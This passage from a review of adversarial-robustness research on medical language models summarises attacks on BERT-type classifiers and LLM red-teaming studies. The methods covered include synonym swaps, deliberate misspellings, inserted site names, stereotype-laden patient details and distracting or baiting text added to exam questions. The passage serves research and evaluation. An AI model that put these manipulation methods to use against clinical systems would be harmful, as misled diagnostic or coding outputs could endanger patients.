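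The effort needed for each study may have added to the delay. An image researcher could apply a standard attack to an open dataset and assume that small pixel changes would not change the diagnosis. A researcher working on clinical notes had to apply for data and pay for clinicians' time to be sure of the labels. Under pressure to publish, many would choose the imaging project. This is a reasonable guess about incentives, but there is little evidence for it. Araujo and colleagues' remark about public data is a rare case of researchers giving a practical reason for what they tested.

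### Reporting guidelines

Medical journals could have created an incentive by asking for adversarial tests. Many use reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper should disclose. TRIPOD covers studies of models that predict a diagnosis or outcome, and CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials of AI systems. Chang and colleagues found that neither required any analysis of a model's security and recommended adding one.

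TRIPOD+AI, the main update since then, was published in 2024 to cover machine learning. Its 27 main items include fairness, the sharing of data and code, and what users should do when input data are missing or of poor quality, but there is still none on how the model behaves under attack. Under CONSORT-AI, authors should describe any analysis of the system's errors or justify its absence, but they could meet that requirement by examining only ordinary mistakes.

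The guidelines' lack of a security item is documented, but it can't explain the gap in testing between images and text, because the guidelines apply to both. Research on attacking medical images grew without any such requirement. Many text studies would also have fallen outside these guidelines. For example, a paper on finding drug names in research articles doesn't predict a patient's outcome or report a trial. A security item would be more likely to affect studies of diagnostic models that read clinical notes.

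## Which biomedical text tasks were tested before large language models, and with what results?

From 2019 to 2023, at least six studies attacked models that classify or compare biomedical text. LLMs have since replaced such models for many purposes, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The first study, *How Robust is Your Automatic Diagnosis Model?* (2019), attacked models that predict diagnoses from clinical notes. Araujo and colleagues then tested models on medical name recognition and sentence similarity, and Raja and Tuwani (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment*, added typing errors to hospital discharge summaries. Mondal (2021), in *BBAEG*, attacked models that detect drug side effects. Moradi and Samwald ran the broadest study, with five tasks, and Fatehi, Alasad and Alawad (2023), in *Towards Adversarial Attacks for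 Clinical Document Classification*, tested a model that sorts cancer reports.

| Study | Task | Dataset | Model | Kind of change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Robust is Your Automatic Diagnosis Model?* | Predicting diagnoses | MIMIC-III clinical notes | Deep learning diagnosis models | Small changes to the text | Predictions changed under white-box and black-box attacks |
| Araujo and colleagues | Named entity recognition | BC5CDR, disease names | BERT | Synonyms | F1 fell from 0.828 to 0.345 |
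| Araujo and colleagues | Sentence similarity | BIOSSES | BERT | Swapped letters | Correlation fell from 0.832 to 0.622 |
| Raja and Tuwani | Diagnosis coding | MIMIC-III discharge summaries | CNN | 30 typing errors | Top-5 precision fell from 0.62 to 0.377 |
| Mondal | Detecting side effects | ADE corpus | BioBERT | Synonyms, misspellings, numbers | Accuracy fell from 87% to 45% |
| Moradi and Samwald | Five tasks | Five datasets | Four BERT-type models | Character changes; word changes | Average falls of 21.0 and 18.9 points |
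| Fatehi and colleagues | Sorting cancer reports | TCGA pathology reports | CNN | "Breast" added three times | Accuracy fell from 96.2% to 23.4% |

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is an older design that detects informative patterns in short runs of neighbouring words. The results cannot be used to rank the tasks by fragility, because the studies used different measures and attacks of very different strengths.

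### Names of diseases and chemicals

Araujo and colleagues fine-tuned two BERT models to find chemical and disease names in BC5CDR, a set of PubMed articles in which annotators had marked 4,409 chemicals and 5,818 diseases. One model had been pretrained on PubMed abstracts alone, the other on PubMed abstracts and MIMIC-III clinical notes.

The measure was again F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines precision (the share of marked names that are correct) with recall (the share of correct names that the model found):

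F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 lies closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a model can't get a high F1 by marking nearly everything or only the few names to which it assigns the highest confidence. When synonyms replaced the original disease names, the second model had a precision of 0.322 and a recall of 0.371, for an F1 of 0.345. In a text with 1,000 disease names, it would find 371 of them and wrongly mark about 780 other stretches of text.

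Araujo and colleagues then fine-tuned the models again, adding an altered copy of the training data. These are the F1 scores for the model that had learned from both abstracts and notes:

| Change to the test text | Diseases: ordinary training | Diseases: trained on the same change | Chemicals: ordinary training | Chemicals: trained on the same change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.828 | 0.805 to 0.835 | 0.894 | 0.887 to 0.891 |
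| Synonyms | 0.345 | 0.808 | 0.741 | 0.880 |
| Neighbouring keys | 0.360 | 0.704 | 0.578 | 0.822 |
| Swapped letters | 0.467 | 0.741 | 0.728 | 0.638 |

F1 fell much more for disease names than for chemical names. Araujo and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of labelled disease names, which gave the attack more words to alter. But F1 is a ratio, so having more names does not by itself lower it. A more likely reason is that many chemical names still look like chemical names after one letter is changed or a related compound is substituted, while disease names are often phrases made of ordinary words.

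The recovery from 0.345 to 0.808 is the study's most impressive result for a defence, but it may overstate what the model learned about synonyms in general, because the training and test synonyms came from the same medical vocabulary. The model could have learned that vocabulary's naming style, and some of the test synonyms may even have appeared in its training data.

On chemicals, one model's score on swapped letters fell from 0.728 to 0.638 after training on swaps, when it would be expected to rise. The table may have switched this model's original scores for swaps and neighbouring keys, listed as 0.728 and 0.578. The model that had learned from abstracts alone scored nearly the reverse, with 0.583 on swaps and 0.708 on neighbouring keys. After training, the two models had almost the same scores, about 0.65 on swaps and 0.82 on neighbouring keys. If the first model's original scores were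 switched back, training would have improved both. This is only a guess, because the paper gives no sign of such an error.

Araujo and colleagues tested each retrained model only on unaltered text and on the kind of change it had trained on, so their results can't show whether training on synonyms helps with misspellings. This omission is important because a hospital can't choose which kind of variation its notes will contain.

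### Similarity scores that rose

Sentence similarity, measured by Pearson's correlation between the model's scores and the human ones, produced stranger results. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores follow a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Misspellings lowered the correlation. In the first model, it fell from 0.832 to 0.656 with neighbouring-key errors and to 0.622 with swapped letters. Synonyms raised it slightly, from 0.832 to 0.844 in the first model and from 0.829 to 0.869 in the other.

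Araujo and colleagues changed only one sentence in each pair. They suggest that some synonyms matched the wording of the other sentence better than the original word did. The result could also be due to chance, since BIOSSES contains only 100 sentence pairs and a few of them can noticeably shift the correlation.

Adversarial training did more harm than good on the sentence similarity task. Training on sentences with swapped letters lowered the correlation on unaltered sentences from 0.832 to 0.615 in one model and from 0.829 to 0.566 in the other. On altered sentences, three of the six scores improved, none by more than 0.03, and the other three fell. Araujo and colleagues conclude that training with adversarial examples made the models more robust "without significant impact" on the original tasks, which is true for recognizing names but not for sentence similarity.

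### Four attack methods on five tasks

Moradi and Samwald's study was much larger. They fine-tuned BioBERT, SciBERT, BioMed-RoBERTa and Bio-ClinicalBERT, which differ mainly in the text they first learned from, on each of five datasets. Then they attacked all 20 combinations with four methods:

- HotFlip, the gradient-based white-box attack, swaps single characters as well as whole words.
- DeepWordBug, a black-box attack, finds the words that most affect the model's scores and misspells them.
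- TextBugger, which they ran in a white-box and a black-box version, tries several misspellings and a replacement word for each important word and keeps the most damaging.
- TextFooler, a black-box attack, replaces important words with near-synonyms.

The table gives averages over the four models. The last two columns are for models trained on both character and word changes.

| Dataset and task | Score on unaltered text | Fall: character changes | Fall: word changes | Regained on altered text | Gained on unaltered text |
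|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioText: relation between a disease and a treatment | 90.8 | 21.0 | 18.1 | 14.9 | 3.6 |
| MedNLI: inference from clinical sentences | 86.2 | 18.9 | 17.9 | 11.9 | 3.5 |
| MedSTS: similarity of clinical sentences | 87.3 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 10.7 | 3.9 |
| PubMed-RCT: role of a sentence in an abstract | 92.0 | 25.2 | 22.8 | 16.2 | 2.3 |
| PubMed-QA: questions about research | 82.5 | 20.1 | 17.9 | 12.4 | 3.1 |

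The overall falls of 21.0 and 18.9 points are averages across different metrics (F1 for two datasets, accuracy for two and a correlation for MedSTS), but the decline is clear. In one published example, a patient "denies any shortness of breath or difficulty breathing" in the first sentence and "any chest pain or shortness of breath" in the second. Human raters scored the pair's similarity at 4.5 out of 5, but BioBERT scored it at 3 when a few letters were out of place.

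Moradi and Samwald suggest that character changes did more damage because BERT-type models split unfamiliar words into smaller pieces. A misspelling produces pieces that rarely appeared in the training text, so the model has learned little about them. They also suggest that simpler tasks are easier to attack, since the largest drops in performance were on PubMed-RCT, where the model only has to decide whether a sentence gives background, objective, method, result or conclusion. Five datasets are too few to separate the effect of simplicity from that of other differences.

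These drops are small compared with those on general text. On MedNLI, TextFooler lowered BioBERT's accuracy from 85.6% to 68.5%, reversing about a fifth of the correct answers. In Morris and colleagues' tests on two general inference datasets, the same attack reversed about 95% of correct answers with its original filters, and between 7% and 15% with much stricter ones. The gap between a fifth and 95% probably arose because Moradi and Samwald's version of the attack rejected more replacement words, or found fewer to try, rather than because the medical models were five times as robust.

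The scores also suggest that some attacks missed the worst case. White-box attacks, which can use the model's gradients, should do at least as much damage as black-box ones. When TextBugger changed words, its white-box version lowered scores by an average of 19.8 points and its black-box version by 18.3. When it changed characters, the white-box version did less damage, lowering scores by 20.3 points compared with 21.8 for the black-box version. Gradients may be a poor guide to choosing misspellings, because the model splits a misspelled word into quite different pieces.

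### Why scores rose on unaltered text

To defend the models, Moradi and Samwald fine-tuned them again on a mixture of original and altered training texts. The altered texts contained character changes, word changes or both, and scores on altered text rose by an average of 11.3 points across the three kinds of training. Training on both kinds of change raised scores most, by 13.2 points, or about two-thirds of the loss from the attacks. Unlike Araujo and colleagues, they tested each model on both kinds of change, and training on character changes alone still raised scores by an average of 11.5 points.

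However, they seem to have tested the retrained models on altered texts made to fool the original models. Retraining may help less against a real attacker, who would search for new weaknesses in the retrained models.

Scores on unaltered text also rose, by 2.4 points on average. This is surprising at first sight because every form of adversarial training in Dong and colleagues' benchmark on retinal images lowered accuracy on unaltered images, by between 9 and 16 points. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Medical Specialty Classification Based on Semiadversarial Data Augmentation*, also cite earlier findings that adding adversarial examples to the training data tends to lower a text model's accuracy.

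Moradi and Samwald attribute the gain to regularisation, meaning that the altered texts kept the models from fitting accidental details of the training data. That is plausible because they added altered copies of the training texts and then fine-tuned from scratch. This is closer to data augmentation, the common practice of enlarging a small dataset with varied copies of its examples, than to adversarial training on images. Image researchers usually keep generating the most damaging noise against the current version of the model, which forces it to stop relying on patterns that are useful but fragile.

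A shortage of training examples partly explains the gains. When models were trained on both kinds of change, MedSTS, which has only 675 training pairs, gained the most (3.9 points), and PubMed-RCT, with about 190,000 training sentences, gained the least (2.3). But 2.3 points is still a lot for a dataset that large, where a shortage of examples can hardly have been the problem.

Zhang and colleagues found some support for training on altered text when they had a model classify 3,140 clinical notes into 18 medical specialties. They ran a synonym attack on the training notes and kept only the intermediate versions, which lowered the model's confidence without changing its answer. They discarded successful adversarial examples, the kind Moradi and Samwald used, because they thought these would mislead the model. Adding the intermediate versions improved accuracy by 15.1%, which suggests that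 altered copies can help considerably when the dataset is small.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 2.4-point gain, since scores rose in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and training mixture. However, the study didn't test whether adding the same number of random paraphrases would raise scores equally, so the benefit may have come from the extra data rather than the attacks. Training may also not improve scores everywhere. In Araujo and colleagues' results, scores for recognising names in unaltered text hardly moved after training, with changes between −0.023 and +0.007.

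### Synonyms chosen for medicine

General attacks replace one word at a time, which works badly for multi-word medical names such as "colorectal adenoma". Mondal's attack, BBAEG, finds drug and disease names, links each to an entry in a drug database or medical vocabulary, and swaps the whole name for a listed synonym. For other words, a BERT model proposes replacements that fit the context. If none of these changes the answer, the attack tries misspellings, and finally writes numbers as words, so that "21-year-old" becomes "twenty-one-year-old".

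Mondal attacked six models that decide whether a sentence mentions a harmful effect of a drug, using sentences from medical literature (the ADE corpus) and tweets. Mondal's attack reduced BioBERT's accuracy from 87% to 45% on the ADE corpus and from 86% to 37% on tweets. Two other attacks reduced it slightly less on the ADE corpus, to 51% for TextFooler and 48% for BAE, which uses a general BERT model to choose replacements.

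TextFooler lowered BioBERT's score by 36 points on the ADE corpus in Mondal's study, but by only 17 to 22 points on each of Moradi and Samwald's five datasets. The tasks differ, so this is only a rough check on Moradi and Samwald's results, but a gap this large suggests that an attack's settings can matter as much as the model being tested.

Mondal's replacements were also easier to accept as synonyms. In one sentence, BBAEG turned "pulmonary eosinophilia" into "Loeffler Syndrome" and "clozapine" into "clozapinum", whereas BAE produced "pulmonary disease" and replaced the drug with "hydrochloride". Two biomedical experts rated 100 altered sentences from each attack on each dataset:

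| Attack | ADE corpus: experts' accuracy | ADE corpus: naturalness (1 to 5) | Tweets: experts' accuracy | Tweets: naturalness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 78% | 3.55 | 85% | 3.78 |
| BAE | 84% | 3.89 | 88% | 3.95 |
| BBAEG | 90% | 4.56 | 94% | 4.23 |

This is some of the best evidence from the period that an attack on biomedical text can leave the correct answer unchanged, but it has limits. The experts disagreed with the official label on up to a tenth of BBAEG's sentences, and they did not label the original sentences for comparison. BBAEG also uses some synonyms that no clinician would write today, such as "dementia praecox", an obsolete name for schizophrenia.

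Medical knowledge made the attack more natural but not much stronger. When Mondal tested parts of the attack separately, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 35 points, and rearranging letters lowered it by 38. Mondal tested no defence and left retraining on the altered sentences to future work.

The studies also disagree about whether learning from biomedical text makes a model more robust. In Mondal's tests on the ADE corpus, the general model RoBERTa lost only 16 points, while BioBERT lost 42 and SciBERT 38. Mondal's explanation is that models familiar with the vocabulary are more sensitive to small changes in it. In Moradi and Samwald's tests on clinical sentences, Bio-ClinicalBERT scored highest under attack, which they credited to its training on clinical notes. Araujo and colleagues concluded that adding clinical notes usually made BERT less robust, but in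 their six tests on names, the models with and without the notes each did better three times. RoBERTa's advantage in Mondal's tests may not carry over to other settings, since BioMed-RoBERTa, a version with extra biomedical training, lost as much as the other models in Moradi and Samwald's tests.

### Discharge summaries and pathology reports

Hospital documents are longer and messier than the sentences in most of these datasets, and a patient usually has several diagnoses at once. Earlier text attacks mostly assumed one label per text. *How Robust is Your Automatic Diagnosis Model?* introduced Clinical-Attacker, a method for attacking models that give each note several labels. According to the paper, it could "easily alter the predictions" on MIMIC-III notes while preserving their medical meaning. The claim about preserving meaning is a strong one, because the paper also says that even small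 changes can greatly alter what a clinical note means.

Raja and Tuwani's attack on diagnosis coding is easier to assess. Their model, a CNN, took a discharge summary as input and ranked the 50 most frequent codes in MIMIC-III. They measured top-5 precision, the share of the five highest-ranked codes that human coders had assigned. The attack used gradients to pick an influential word, tried every single typing error in it, kept the most damaging one, and repeated this up to 30 times on different words. For comparison, they ran a version that picked words at random.

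| Top-5 precision, by choice of words | None misspelled | 10 misspelled | 20 misspelled | 30 misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential words | 0.62 | 0.549 | 0.462 | 0.377 |
| Random words | 0.62 | 0.592 | 0.574 | 0.567 |

Few experiments on biomedical text separate adversarial from natural robustness as clearly as this one. The summaries averaged about 1,400 words, so 30 typing errors affected just over 2% of the words. Deliberately placed errors reduced the model's correct codes from about three in five to fewer than two in five. Placing the errors at random caused less than a quarter of that drop. The random test still used the most damaging typing error for each word, so it overstates the effect of ordinary hasty typing.

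In one summary, misspelling words such as "tracheostomy" removed mechanical ventilation from the top five codes. In another, for a heart bypass patient, 20 errors in words such as "coronary" and "artery" reduced top-5 precision from 1.0 to 0.2. The attack occasionally raised precision instead, in one case from 0.2 to 0.8, so a better version would have lowered the average further.

The weakness lay partly in how the software prepared the text. It replaced every word that appeared fewer than three times in the training summaries with a single marker for unknown words, so the misspelling "tacheostomy" would have been lost as if deleted. Raja and Tuwani suggest, but did not test, correcting spelling with a dictionary built from clinical documents. They expect this to solve only part of the problem.

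They chose the 50 most frequent codes because rarer ones seemed too easy to attack. They reasoned that the model had seen too few examples of rare codes to learn anything subtler than keywords, so adding or removing a few could change whether it assigned such a code. The dataset contains 8,921 codes, so the scores probably understate how fragile a full coding system of this type would have been.

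Fatehi and colleagues used a cruder attack on a CNN that sorted 6,360 pathology reports from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US research collection, into 25 cancer sites. They added the name of a site to each report without using the model's internals. Adding "breast" once at the end lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 80.0%, adding it three times lowered accuracy to 23.4%, and adding it five times lowered accuracy to 14.9%. The names of rarer cancers had less effect, and adding "sarcoma" three times left accuracy at 75.9%.

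Position also mattered, as three copies of "breast" scattered through the report lowered accuracy only to 71.9%. Increasing the number of copies at the end from five to 20 made no further difference. The network's design can explain both results. The network processed runs of three, four and five words and kept only the strongest signal of each type, so five copies in a row already produced the largest signal the word could give.

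Reports with stray words added at the end would look odd, but a pathologist could still read the diagnosis. Another attack replaced every site name in a report with "breast", which lowered accuracy to 37.7%. This attack is harder to defend as a fair test, because a lung cancer report that mentions only the breast may no longer have the same correct answer. Misspelling the site names lowered accuracy to 92.3%. The way Fatehi and colleagues scrambled the letters made no difference, because the network treated every misspelling as an unknown word.

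As a defence, Fatehi and colleagues removed the 25 site names from the reports when training a new model. Its accuracy on unaltered reports was 95.4%, less than a point lower than before, and stayed at 95.4% under every attack that added words. The filter removed the very words that the attack used, but an attacker who knew about it could try "mammary", or a type of tumour found mainly in the breast, which the study did not test. The experiment does show that the first model relied on site names it did not need, and that removing such a shortcut can leave accuracy almost unchanged.

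### Attacks on coded records

Related research attacks models that use structured records rather than free text. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, altered the vital signs and laboratory values that a neural network used to predict deaths in hospital. They limited the attack to a few measurements, because changing many at once could amount to giving the patient a new disease. Unusually, they used the attack to find measurements in which a small error can reverse a prediction, and which staff should therefore record with particular care.

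Diagnosis codes are closer to text, since both consist of separate symbols. In *MedAttacker*, Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021) attacked three models that predict heart failure, kidney disease or dementia from insurance claims. Patients averaged about 40 visits with four or five codes each, and the attacker could replace up to five codes with others from the same category. Averaged over the three models, the new method succeeded on 11.8% of heart failure cases, 14.6% of kidney disease cases and 15.3% of dementia cases, while random replacements succeeded on about 1%. The researchers also adapted attacks from general text by treating each visit as a sentence and each code as a word. The best of these came within one percentage point of the new method on kidney disease and dementia.

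Label preservation is a problem here too. In one example, three replacements lowered a patient's predicted risk of heart failure from 0.70 to 0.33. One replaced lumbago, or lower back pain, with a neck disorder. These are different conditions, though Ye and colleagues consider them similar because they share a category.

### Tasks and languages left untested

None of the six studies attacked a model that writes text, such as summaries of patient records. They tested several other tasks only narrowly. Araujo and colleagues looked for names in research articles, not clinical notes. The questions in PubMed-QA concern published research, not individual patients. Raja and Tuwani used ICD-9 codes, which US hospitals replaced with a newer version in 2015. None of the studies tested document screening, in which a model picks out the relevant papers for a review, though Araujo and colleagues planned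 to do so later.

Models may be vulnerable on tasks that no one has tested. Chang and colleagues hypothesize that an attack that has worked on one medical task will probably work on another with similar data and models, but they say this needs experiments. The results on text give the hypothesis some support, since misspellings lowered scores on nearly every task where researchers tried them.

All six studies used English. In the same period, *Adversarial training based lattice LSTM for Chinese clinical named entity recognition* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) used adversarial training to find medical names in Chinese health records, because tiny changes can make neural models unstable. Methods developed for English do not always transfer to Chinese, which has no spaces between words. Many people also type Chinese by entering the pronunciation and choosing a character from a list, so a typical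 slip produces a real character with the same sound but the wrong meaning. A test based on neighbouring letters of an English keyboard would miss such errors.

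## How do large language models respond when medical questions are altered?

Researchers had to fine-tune a BERT-type model on each task before they could attack it. An LLM can answer medical questions without fine-tuning, so tests of LLMs usually start from examination questions. The most common source is MedQA, which contains multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Most questions describe a patient and ask for the diagnosis, the next test or the best treatment. Researchers record the model's answer, alter the question and ask again. *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (Wang, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) describes rephrased symptoms, spelling mistakes and irrelevant clauses as common alterations.

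The methods for altering questions also changed. TextFooler replaces words with similar ones from a list, whereas many newer tests use a second LLM to write whole sentences and revise them based on the target model's answers. These alterations read much more naturally than TextFooler's. But an LLM can accidentally change the correct answer as easily as a list of synonyms can, so label preservation is still a problem.

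### Misleading details about the patient

An early example, *MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4 Turbo to attack seven models on 1,181 MedQA questions. The targets included GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a second copy of GPT-4 Turbo. The attacker knew the correct answer and added details about the patient, such as income, habits or country of origin, to draw the target towards a wrong option. It was instructed to appeal only to medical misconceptions and stereotypes, and to leave the correct answer unchanged. After a failed attempt, it received the target's reasoning and its confidence in each option, then planned a new attack, up to five times.

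One question described a six-year-old boy with sickle cell disease. The attacker added that his parents were immigrants who relied on herbal remedies, that he often visited hospital for minor complaints, and that the family came from a region where another blood disorder, haemoglobin C, was common. GPT-3.5 switched its answer to haemoglobin C. The original answer was still correct because the blood test indicated sickle cell disease. But the attacker also gave the boy a sibling with a third inherited blood disorder, and family history is medical evidence, not a stereotype.

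Accuracy fell with each attempt, though by less each time. After five attempts, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored about the same as the average human examinee (76.6%). In 10% to 20% of the cases where GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 Turbo changed its answer, the explanation mentioned none of the added details, so a clinician reading it could not have told what caused the change.

Ness and colleagues also checked whether individual successful attacks could be due to chance. For each of a few examples that doctors on the team found interesting, they generated 30 controls with the same sentence structure but harmless content. In one control, the immigrant parents became researchers. The sickle cell attack shifted the model's answer more than any of its controls did. For the other examples, between 10% and 63% of the controls had at least as large an effect (p-values of 0.1 to 0.63). A changed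 answer can therefore look like the result of a stereotype when harmless text could have had the same effect.

### The dynamic red-teaming study

*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, by Jiazhen Pan and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in a journal in July 2026. The team tested 16 models on MedQA by red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. The models ranged from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to the June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

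The median score on the original questions was 86%. It fell to 80% when the researchers replaced the instruction that only one option was correct with an instruction that more than one could be. Four models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, still scored above 90%, while Llama 4 Scout, Gemma 3 and MedGemma lost more than 35%.

For each model, the team took 100 questions that it had answered correctly and let an automated attacker, built on o3, alter them with six tools:

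| Tool | Alteration | Correct answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | Replace the correct option with "none of the options are correct" or similar | The new statement |
| Question inversion | Ask, for example, which drugs are *not* the best choice | All the other options |
| Physiological impossibility | Insert an impossible value, such as a body temperature of 48 °C, and an option saying that the text contains false information | The new option |
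| Choice expansion | Lengthen the list from four or five options to eight or nine | Unchanged |
| Narrative distraction | Add an irrelevant story, such as a pet's illness | Unchanged |
| Cognitive bait | Add three sentences favouring a wrong option, for example that colleagues prefer it | Unchanged |

The attacker had up to five rounds per question. It started with one or two tools, tried larger combinations if those failed, and stopped at the first wrong answer. The models eventually gave wrong answers to 94% of the questions they had first answered correctly. For o4-mini, the most robust model, the rate was 69%. The 94% is labeled a median in the text but a mean in a figure caption. It is more likely a median, because the rates for commercial models (86.7%) and open ones (98%) would put the mean nearer 92%.

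The 94% counts every question on which at least one of five attempts succeeded, so the error rate on any single alteration can be much lower. If each attempt had an independent 43% chance of succeeding, for example, at least one of the five would succeed on 94% of questions. The real attempts were not independent, because the attacker could see what had already failed.

Half of the tools also change the correct answer, so they do not produce adversarial examples in the usual sense. They test whether the model adjusts its answer to the changed question. An answer that ignores the word "not" or a temperature of 48 °C is a real mistake, but the scoring was strict. On an inverted question with five options, the model had to name all four options other than the original answer, and naming three counted as a failure. This rule probably explains some of the 60% average failure rate for question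 inversion, the most effective single tool.

Two physicians checked 100 altered questions from each of three tools. They accepted 97% of the questions with impossible values, 96% of the inverted questions and 86% of those with longer lists of options. About one in seven of the longer lists was faulty, which may have inflated the failure rate. The evidence on cognitive bait, the tool closest to MedFuzz, is unclear because the paper calls it highly effective in one place and ineffective on MedQA in another.

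### Open-ended questions and clinical cases

Pan and colleagues then used HealthBench, a set of open-ended health questions that 262 physicians helped to write. Each question comes with criteria for a good response, such as referring the patient to an emergency department. They tested 192 cases on the six models with the best initial scores, the highest of which was only 42%, by o3. The attacker chose a criterion that the model had met and rewrote the question once, using a distraction, bait or an impossible value. On average, the new response failed the chosen criterion in 76% of cases, and every model's rate was above 70%. The differences between the six models could be due to chance.

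This is stronger evidence than the 94%, because the attacker had only one attempt per case and physicians accepted at least 92% of the rewritten questions from each tool. GPT-4.1 graded the responses and agreed with physicians on 189 of 197 items. However, the attacker chose its criterion, and a long free-text answer may omit a recommendation after any change of wording, so the 76% would be easier to interpret alongside the failure rate for a harmless rewording.

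A third experiment controlled better for random variation. The team gave 15 models 415 multiple-choice questions about clinical cases, asked each question five times and took the majority answer. They then altered the case and did the same. Adding one sentence, such as an appeal to a senior doctor's opinion or a memorable recent case, changed the majority answer 81.1% of the time. Changing the patient's stated identity (24.0%), emotional tone (24.1%) or style of language (23.9%) had much less effect. These figures include any change of answer, whether or not the new answer was worse.

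### Why the score on preselected questions can only fall

Researchers have good reason to keep only the questions that a model first answered correctly, because a wrong answer to an altered question reveals little about robustness if the model could not answer the original. But the model's score then starts at 100%, so it can only fall, and it may fall even if the alteration has no effect.

Suppose a researcher gives a model the same 1,000-question test twice without altering anything. The model always answers 700 questions correctly and 100 incorrectly. It has a 50% chance of answering each of the other 200 correctly each time. The numbers are invented and show the expected results.

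| Questions | Number | Correct in first run | Correct in second run | Correct in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Unsure | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Always wrong | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 800 | 750 |

The model scores 80% both times. But if a researcher keeps only the 800 questions the model got right in the first run, the score falls from 100% to 93.75%, and the researcher could report that 6.25% of the answers "flipped". Another 50 answers went from wrong to right, but those questions are no longer in the sample. If the researcher repeats the test up to five times and stops at the first error, the model will miss about 97 of the 100 questions in the sample that it is unsure about. That gives a flip rate of 12%, even though the questions are identical each time.

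A second run on the unaltered questions serves as a control, because it measures how many errors occur without any alteration. Suppose the control run produces 50 errors in 800 questions, or 6.25%. If an alteration also makes the model fail on 80 of the 700 questions it always got right, the altered run produces 130 errors, or 16.25%. Subtracting the control's 6.25% leaves 10%, the true effect of the alteration.

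Pan and colleagues ran every model except o3 at a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, and at 0 the same question should nearly always get the same answer. A trivial change of wording can still change an answer the model is unsure of, and MedFuzz included control versions to test for this. But chance can't account for the 94%. For a model that scores 80%, five random re-runs could produce a flip rate of at most 67%, and only if the model were equally unsure of every question.

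### Swapped drug and disease names

Random substitution served as a comparison in *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, where Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024) replaced the drug or disease named in one of the wrong options. The patient's history and the correct option stayed the same. Replacements came from lists of about 2,300 drugs and 9,800 diseases. The researchers either drew a name at random or favoured names close in meaning to the correct answer, and they allowed one attempt or eight. These are the success rates on MedQA questions that mention diseases:

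| Model | Accuracy before attack | Random name, 1 attempt | Similar name, 1 attempt | Random name, 8 attempts | Similar name, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xl (general, 3 billion parameters) | 33.5% | 11.0% | 16.1% | 27.2% | 38.8% |
| Flan-UL2 (general, 20 billion) | 39.6% | 10.1% | 15.7% | 25.8% | 34.9% |
| MedAlpaca (medical, 7 billion) | 48.8% | 9.9% | 13.3% | 25.2% | 30.1% |
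| Palmyra-Med (medical, 20 billion) | 44.1% | 16.9% | 21.5% | 33.2% | 35.1% |

In every model, eight random attempts did more damage than one well-chosen attempt, so the number of attempts mattered more than how well they were chosen. Some of the similar names may themselves be defensible answers, which would inflate the figures in the columns for similar names.

In one example, a man with chest pain on exertion needed a beta-blocker and a statin, and the model chose the option with both. The researchers then replaced the beta-blocker in a different, wrong option with N-acetylglucosamine, a food supplement. This made the wrong option easier to rule out, but the model switched to a third, unchanged option. That looks more like general instability than confusion about the new name.

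All of these models are small and long out of date. Before the attack, they answered only 33% to 49% of the questions correctly, while modern LLMs often score above 90% on the same questions. The attack's success rates are therefore very weak evidence about current systems.

### False claims and everyday wording

People who ask health questions may repeat a false claim they have read or use everyday words for medical terms. Zhao and Yang (2026) compared how these affect language models in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*. They used 100 questions from MedQA, 100 from PubMedQA and 100 tweets whose attitude to COVID-19 vaccines the model had to classify. In one version, they added a false health claim and a warning that evidence did not support it. In the other, they replaced medical terms with everyday ones from a consumer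 health vocabulary. They averaged the scores over the three datasets.

| Model | Unaltered | False claim added | Everyday wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 67.3% | 68.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 45.3% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.0% | 54.0% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% |

False claims lowered scores by 7.2 points on average, and everyday wording lowered them by 1.4. The drop from false claims ranged from 2.4 points for Llama to 12.4 for Mistral. Zhao and Yang write that the confidence intervals for the unaltered and false-claim scores do not overlap, but in their table this is true only of Mistral.

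Even claims that were not closely related to the question could change a model's answer. When a claim about intensive-care triage accompanied a question on whether men and women differ in survival after lung cancer surgery, three of the four models changed their answer from a correct "yes" to "maybe". Everyday wording occasionally caused errors too. After the researchers reworded the names of blood tests in one question, two models could no longer match them to the answer options.

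Zhao and Yang kept every question, including those a model had first answered incorrectly, so scores could rise as well as fall. Qwen2.5's score on MedQA rose from 63% to 65% when they added false claims. Qwen2.5 and GPT-4.1 nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers, far more than their net losses of 6 and 8 points, because some answers went from wrong to right and others from one wrong option to another. Counting only lost correct answers would have made both models look more fragile.

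All four models are small and were released between 2023 and April 2025. False content may well do more harm than informal wording in larger models too, but the size of the losses would probably differ.

### Typing errors, wrong words and missing words

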